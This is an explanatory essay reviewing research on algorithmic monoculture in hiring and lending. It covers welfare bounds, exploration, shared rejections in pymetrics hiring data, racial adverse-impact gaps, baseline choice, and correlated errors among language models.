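Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how much welfare could be lost when firms choose for themselves. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) settles this for a more general version of the two-firm model, with any number of firms and any mixture of private and shared rankings. It proves that in any equilibrium, where no firm would gain by switching alone, the firms achieve at least half of the best possible social welfare. This means that the price of anarchy, the best possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, is at most 2. In the example with candidates worth 2, 1 and 0, it is about 1.01.

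The proof compares an equilibrium with the best arrangement. For each firm, it checks whether an earlier firm in the equilibrium has already hired the candidate whom that firm would hire in the best arrangement.

- If the candidates already taken account for at least half of the best total, the equilibrium is worth at least that half, because it includes all of them.
- If not, the candidates still available account for more than half. Each firm could switch to the ranking it would use in the best arrangement, and on average would do at least as well as its available candidate. Since no firm gains by switching, the equilibrium must already be worth at least as much as all those switches would bring, which is more than half of the best total.

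The second step requires that rankings always be at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever the other candidates are placed. Mallows rankings and rankings with Gaussian or Laplacian errors meet this condition. For mildly biased rankings, the bound rises gradually. It is about 2.6 if the right order can be as little as 80 per cent as likely as the wrong one. With no limit on bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

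The bound also assumes that no candidate has a negative value, but employers may worry about hiring someone who costs more than they produce. When Kleinberg and Raghavan allowed for such workers, they constructed cases in which the best arrangement has positive welfare but the equilibrium has negative welfare.

Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the bound cannot be much lower in general. Their example has many firms and a very large pool of candidates, only two of whom have any value, one worth 1 and the other nearly as much. One shared algorithm always ranks the best candidate first and everyone else at random. Another ranks both valuable candidates high enough to be hired, but in random places. Every firm would do better on average if all of them used the second algorithm, but each prefers the first because it offers a better chance at the top candidate, and total welfare falls by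 almost half. Both arrangements are monocultures, so the bound measures the welfare lost when firms choose for themselves, which is not quite the same as the welfare lost to monoculture.

The philosopher Brian Hedden and Raghavan, who helped devise the two-firm model, argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that monoculture is less of a problem than critics suppose. They take the bound as evidence that markets limit the harm. Peng and Garg's model forces every firm to use the shared ranking, whereas a real firm could profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. The two-firm example supports this up to a point, since one firm keeps its staff if the algorithm is only slightly better. But Kleinberg and colleagues proved their bound for firms that hire in turn, and they left Peng and Garg's kind of market as an open question. Even where the bound applies,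 it permits a loss of up to half, so the case for expecting small losses rests more on the worked examples.

### Combining the evaluators

The case for polyculture depends largely on the assumption that errors are independent. Hedden and Raghavan think this assumption is unrealistic for both people and machines. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Hiring algorithms often share data, as lenders' models do. A firm gains less from a separate opinion when the errors are more alike.

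They also point out that a monoculture can combine several evaluators. Every firm could share an ensemble, which is an algorithm that combines the scores of several others. If the ensemble gave each candidate the highest of those scores, it would select the best candidates in Peng and Garg's many-firm market, just as polyculture does. Averaging the scores is often better, because it uses all of them instead of only the highest.

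Hedden and Raghavan tested this in a simulated market of 1,000 candidates whose true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each evaluator's error had a standard deviation of 0.5. They compared three systems:

- an ordinary monoculture, with one noisy score per candidate for all firms;
- a polyculture, with an independent score from each firm;
- an ensemble monoculture, in which all firms used the average of the polyculture's scores.

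They ran the comparison 1,000 times for each number of firms, both with firms hiring one person each in random order and with firms filling ten jobs each in a stable matching. The ensemble always hired the best people, polyculture came close behind, and the ordinary monoculture was somewhat further back. The ensemble does better than one shared score because averaging reduces error. With a single score, the hires' expected lead over the average candidate is about 89 per cent of the lead that the best possible hires would have. Averaging ten independent scores cuts the standard deviation of the error to 0.16 and raises the figure to about 99 per cent.

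So polyculture's informational advantage comes from many independent judgements, and firms can keep it while sharing one ranking if somebody collects those judgements. That may take too much work. An ensemble of hiring managers would have to ask every manager about every candidate, which, as Hedden and Raghavan admit, might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm. It might also be hard to keep the judgements independent once everybody relied on the combined score.

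### Too little exploration

Hedden and Raghavan find another objection more compelling. An algorithm that always recommends whoever looks best now may never learn that it has underrated somebody. If a few recruiters skip a candidate's profile, a hiring platform may stop showing it, and nobody finds out whether the candidate was any good. With several separate systems, one of them may still show the candidate to recruiters.

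They modelled this with a bandit problem, in which two options pay off with different, unknown probabilities. A thousand people arrive one after another, and each picks the option with the better record in the results they can see. Under monoculture, everyone sees all earlier results. Under polyculture, people belong to separate groups and see only their own group's earlier results, plus a small starting sample that everyone shares. Society fails if the combined results at the end do not show the better option ahead.

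Monoculture failed more often at every size of starting sample, and more groups meant fewer failures. Hedden and Raghavan proved that this holds in general, given enough time. An unlucky early run can make people abandon the better option for good. If this happens to one group with probability p, it happens to all of k separate groups with probability pᵏ, as with the lenders' independent errors. If at least one group settles on each option, the combined results eventually show which is better. But until somebody combines them, the unlucky groups keep choosing the worse option.

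Hiring differs from this model because two firms cannot employ the same person, so some firms must try candidates lower on the list. Hedden and Raghavan therefore ran another simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. In each round the firms took turns to hire the best remaining candidate by their own estimates, and then everyone saw how all the hires had performed. For every number of firms they tried, polyculture still did better than ordinary monoculture, both in the performance of the people hired and in how well an observer with all the data could pick out the best candidates at the end.

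Part of that advantage comes from extra information. Each of the ten firms in the polyculture began with its own five observations of every candidate, for a total of 50 per candidate, while the ten firms in the monoculture shared a single set of five. When Hedden and Raghavan gave an ensemble monoculture all the polyculture's starting observations, it made much better hires than the polyculture and identified the best candidates about as well. The two-option simulation better isolates the effect of exploration, because both systems began with the same data.

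A single algorithm can also be designed to explore. One well-known method adds a bonus to the score of any option about which little is known. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study by Danielle Li and colleagues, who applied such a method to a Fortune 500 company's hiring data. They found that it selected a more demographically diverse group than methods that took the highest predicted scores. An employer may not want to hire an uncertain candidate just so that other employers can learn from the result. Still, Google, Netflix and LinkedIn already run experiments of this kind on their users, and some exploration happens without them when people have different tastes or ignore the recommendation.

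## Do shared algorithms reject the same people everywhere?

Theorists of hiring mostly study how good the hired people are. Applicants also have to worry that whatever led one employer to reject them will lead all the others to reject them too.

### Measuring outcome homogenization

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues compared how often every system fails the same person with how often this would happen if the failures were independent:

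H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Here k is the number of systems and fᵢ is the share of people whom system i fails. A failure can be a rejection or a mistake. Suppose three employers each reject half of 1,000 applicants. If they decide independently, about 125 people will get three rejections. If 250 people get three rejections, H is 2. If the employers share one algorithm, they all reject the same 500 people and H is 4.

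Dividing by the expected rate keeps H from rising just because the systems are strict or inaccurate. But it also makes values hard to compare between markets. If ten employers shared that algorithm instead of three, H would be 512, although the same 500 people would be shut out.

Bommasani and colleagues proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems built from the same data or models will more often fail the same people. They tested it in 2022 on models that are small by today's standards, and counted wrong predictions as failures. They used German credit records and US census data to train models for different tasks, such as predicting whether somebody had a job or health insurance. They trained some sets of models on the same people's records and others on separate samples. Sharing records generally raised H, but the difference shrank as the samples grew. In the census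 data, homogenization was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, where H stayed near 1, so an auditor who compares only groups could miss it.

Shared general-purpose models gave mixed results. In a test of predicting whether celebrities in photographs wore earrings or a necklace, models based on CLIP, a general image model, failed on the same people less often than models trained from scratch on the celebrity photographs. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suspected that CLIP's much broader training data kept the models from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. Their experiments with text came closer to what they expected. Models that left a shared language model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top had more overlap in their failures than models that adjusted the shared part.

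### Four million job applications

Four of the five researchers later studied real hiring decisions. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people sent to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used one vendor, pymetrics, which has applicants play online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. On average the models recommended 58 per cent of applications. The researchers count the other 42 per cent as rejections, because a position attracted 2,404 applications on average and recruiters were unlikely to look at those the model had not recommended.

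Of the 35,712 people who applied to four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation, compared with 4 per cent of the 522 who applied to exactly ten. The second figure is less reliable because it comes from a much smaller group and represents only about 21 people.

The researchers compared these rates with a baseline of independence:

P₀ = (1/N) Σᵢ Πⱼ (1 − sⱼ)

N is the number of applicants, sⱼ is the share of position j's applicants whom the model recommended, and the product covers the positions person i applied to. In effect, the formula replaces each of a person's applications with one from a randomly chosen applicant for the same position. If every position rejected 42 per cent of applicants, the baseline would be about 3 per cent for four applications and 0.02 per cent for ten. The observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications.

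Identical models explain little of this excess. Different companies shared 42 of the models, but very few people applied to two employers that used the same one. More often, different models scored the same games. pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could count against somebody at many employers.

To find out whether applying more widely would help, the researchers asked pymetrics to run 1,000 random applicants through 495 models, and got results for 939. Each of the 939 received recommendations from at least 52 models, so none was rejected everywhere. Because people do not apply for every kind of job, the researchers then limited each person to models that had also judged somebody who applied to the same positions, about 145 models on average. With this limit, people needed 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1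 per cent, compared with 10 under the baseline. A recommendation only meant that a recruiter might consider the applicant.

### Racial gaps that pooled figures hide

American regulators look for "adverse impact", which occurs when a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most selected group's and the gap is statistically significant. Across all the pymetrics applications together, no racial group fell below that line. The results for separate positions were worse:

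| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Pooling can hide such gaps because a group may do badly at some positions and well at others. If a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the overall rates for men and women could still be equal. If the models for positions with adverse impact had recommended every group at the rate of the most selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people would have passed. The games contain no obvious demographic information, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model.

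Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary for general readers, calls this "real discrimination". The study itself is worded more cautiously. Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law. The researchers also could not tell whether a fairer model would have served the employers equally well.

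### Could differences between applicants explain the excess?

The claim about repeated rejection, unlike the racial gaps, depends on a comparison with independent decisions. As the example of garbled credit records showed, even decision-makers who don't share a model can reject the same people more often than they would if their decisions were independent. The same will happen in hiring if some applicants are weaker candidates for most of the jobs they want.

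A made-up example shows this effect could be large enough to explain the pymetrics figures. Suppose every employer decides independently, but one applicant in eight has a 0.9 probability of rejection each time and everyone else has a probability of about 0.35. The overall rejection rate would be 42 per cent, as in the pymetrics data. Of people with four applications, 9.5 per cent would be rejected everywhere, as would 4.4 per cent of those with ten, close to the observed 10 and 4 per cent. People who get rejected also have more reason to keep applying, which may raise the rates among those with many applications.

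The researchers' main evidence against this explanation comes from an experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious résumés to 108 large American companies. Bommasani and colleagues treated résumés with the same name, race, gender and other tested traits as one applicant. The share of these "applicants" rejected by every company they applied to was then close to the baseline. With three applications, for example, 41.6 per cent heard from nobody, against an expected 43.8 per cent. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be a distinctive feature of centralized screening.

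However, Kline and his colleagues designed the résumés to be equally appealing apart from the traits they were testing. That removed most of the differences in merit that could lead separate employers to reject the same person. The experiment therefore can't show whether real applicants to unconnected employers would also exceed the baseline. A better test would follow real people applying to employers with different vendors.

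### Choosing a baseline

Researchers who compare language models face the same problem. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, start from a common baseline for two models that are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If their errors are independent, they should both be right or both be wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two models that are each right 70 per cent of the time would agree 58 per cent of the time if their errors were independent across all questions. But suppose half the questions are easy and each model gets 95 per cent of them right, while half are hard and each gets 45 per cent right. Two models whose errors are independent on each kind of question will then agree about 70 per cent of the time. Using 58 per cent as the baseline would wrongly attribute the extra 12 points to monoculture.

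When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline, most of the excess agreement between models in two large collections of test results disappeared, and some strong positive correlations became slightly negative. They also proved that a baseline can explain too much, because for any pattern of right and wrong answers, some baseline with enough hidden factors will make the models look independent.

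The result also depends on which models are compared. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess correlation, because their method classed the questions that these models all missed as hard. The correlation reappeared once they added other companies' models. A real monoculture can therefore be difficult to detect when all the models compared belong to it. Jo and colleagues advise researchers to decide on theoretical grounds which similarities a baseline should account for, try several reasonable baselines and explain any disagreement. In the more varied collection, models clustered more by developer and family than by their strengths in particular subjects, which Jo and colleagues take as evidence of some monoculture.

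In hiring, an applicant's merit is the equivalent of a question's difficulty. A baseline that ignores merit will exaggerate monoculture. But if researchers estimated merit from pymetrics' own scores, they would mistake any error its models shared for a weakness in the applicant. They need outside evidence, such as how rejected applicants performed in jobs they found elsewhere. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such measure. Their data show that one vendor's models often rejected the same people, but not how many of those people deserved to pass.

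### Does it matter if the number of jobs is fixed?

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, a co-author of both studies led by Bommasani, has argued that systemic exclusion is wrong even when its victims do not belong to any particular social group. Hedden and Raghavan explain that she bases this on contractualism, a moral theory in which the test of a system is whether the people it affects could reasonably reject it. In her view, people whom a shared algorithm shuts out everywhere could reasonably reject it if a cheap and workable alternative would reduce exclusion rather than shift it to others. Her preferred alternative is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening. She thinks an applicant has a real chance at a job only if a human will consider the application.

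Hedden and Raghavan reject that idea of a chance, because a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance of winning the title when the season began. Their main reply, which they take from Peng and Garg, is that a shared algorithm does not change the number of jobs. If 100 people compete for 60 jobs, 40 will go without, whether or not the firms share a ranking. One rejection need not lead to others, because the runner-up at one firm may be the top remaining candidate at the next. They note a small exception, which is that firms that all pursue the same candidates may fail to fill some jobs.

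This reply doesn't apply if every firm accepts anyone who scores above a fixed threshold. More people then succeed under polyculture, but Hedden and Raghavan point out that this assumes there are more jobs. That assumption is odd for hiring but more natural for lending, since a bank can often approve one more good borrower without turning another away.

The effect is different when algorithms choose which applications a human will read. Suppose ten employers each read the top 25 of the same 100 applications. If they share a ranking, they all read the same 25, and the other 75 go unread. If their rankings are independent, only about six applications go unread. The number of jobs is the same, but far more people get considered. Hedden and Raghavan accept that being considered can bring confidence or interview practice, but think it usually does little for people who don't get the job. The pymetrics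 study measured exclusion from human review, so its figures matter more if Creel is right about the value of human consideration.

A fixed number of jobs also leaves open who goes without them. It might seem that one algorithm is more likely than many to shut out a whole racial group. Hedden and Raghavan reply that this depends on the algorithms:

- If all rankings are random, any group is equally likely to be shut out under either system.
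- If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, monoculture is worse.
- If none does, a shared algorithm cannot exclude a whole group, but a polyculture still could by bad luck, since even a person whom every firm ranks second may get no job.

They also consider whether a shared algorithm would leave the same people jobless year after year. They answer that any decent algorithm would respond to new qualifications and recent work, and that a polyculture of accurate algorithms might also keep rejecting the same people. The first point applies poorly to the pymetrics models, because they scored only the games and kept using the results for 330 days.

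Some philosophers think people should have chances in proportion to their merit, which a fixed shared ranking does not give them. This view could support Creel's proposal to randomize. Hedden and Raghavan doubt the view, but argue that even if it were right, it would not settle whether to randomize. If two candidates deserve chances of 0.9 and 0.1, hiring the stronger one for certain comes closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

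### Do different models make different mistakes?

Employers could try to avoid shared mistakes by using models from different companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one leaderboard, where random guessing would give 33 per cent. On another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may only reflect that some wrong answers are more plausible than others. When Jo and colleagues accounted for question difficulty in data from the same two leaderboards, much of the excess correlation disappeared.

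Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate real résumés and simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If all firms share one model, 75 per cent of applicants get no interview. When 20 firms used models picked at random, the figure fell to about 20 per cent, whereas independent random choices would leave out only 0.3 per cent. Using different models therefore shut out far fewer applicants, but it did not make the firms' decisions independent. Some of the 20 per cent may have been unsuitable.

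The results changed when the researchers fixed the number of jobs at 30 for 60 applicants. As Peng and Garg had predicted, successful applicants got employers they liked better when all firms shared a model. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job under a shared model, but multiplied it by seven when firms ranked people at random. Accuracy mattered more than variety in this test, since the firms made their best hires with the newest models from each company, even though these models' ratings were more alike than those of models picked at random.

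Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found even closer agreement in forecasting. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Spiro estimates that the three together were equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters. The usual formula for this number, n/(1 + (n − 1)r), gives 1.2 for n = 3 and r = 0.77.

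That probably overstates how many flaws the models share. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two sensible forecasters who each give an unlikely event a 10 per cent chance will have an error of −0.9 if it happens. Surprising events therefore raise the correlation even when nobody has reasoned badly. Spiro also looked for signs that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters after ChatGPT's release and found none, but the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated.

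### Can one dataset produce independent models?

If models make the same mistakes because they learned from the same data, one remedy is to train each on its own data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), a theoretical paper, works out how far this is necessary. If a model trained on a random sample has probability q of misjudging a particular person, then t models trained on separate samples will all misjudge that person with probability qᵗ, as with independent lenders. But training them separately takes t times as much data.

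Training many models on one sample will not help if the sample lacks the necessary information. Suppose 1 per cent of applicants are qualified but look unlike other qualified applicants. A random sample of 100 people has a 37 per cent chance of including none of them, and then every model trained on it may reject such applicants. Reducing that chance to 0.1 per cent takes a sample of about 690 people. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the amount of data must grow in proportion to log(1/γ) to bring the probability that all the models are wrong below γ, even if the number of models stays the same.

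More models can help when the errors come from random choices that the training method makes, such as its starting point. The proof covers methods that are "pointwise replicable". If such a method makes the same random choices on two different samples, its predictions about any given person will match with probability at least 1 − ρ. Suppose somebody runs it k times on one sample, with new random choices each time. If q is below one half, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of possible samples, the probability that all k models misjudge the person is at most

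(2q + √ρ)ᵏ

With q = 0.1, ρ = 0.0001 and five models, this limit is about 0.0004, and it holds for at least 99 per cent of samples. But the amount of data such a method needs grows roughly as 1/ρ² or faster, so a very small ρ requires a lot of data. Cohen and colleagues say that for a modest number of models it is more practical to collect extra data and train each model on its own share. They warn that training several models on one dataset can give a false sense of security. Employers who buy from rival vendors could have the same problem if the vendors' data leave out the same people.
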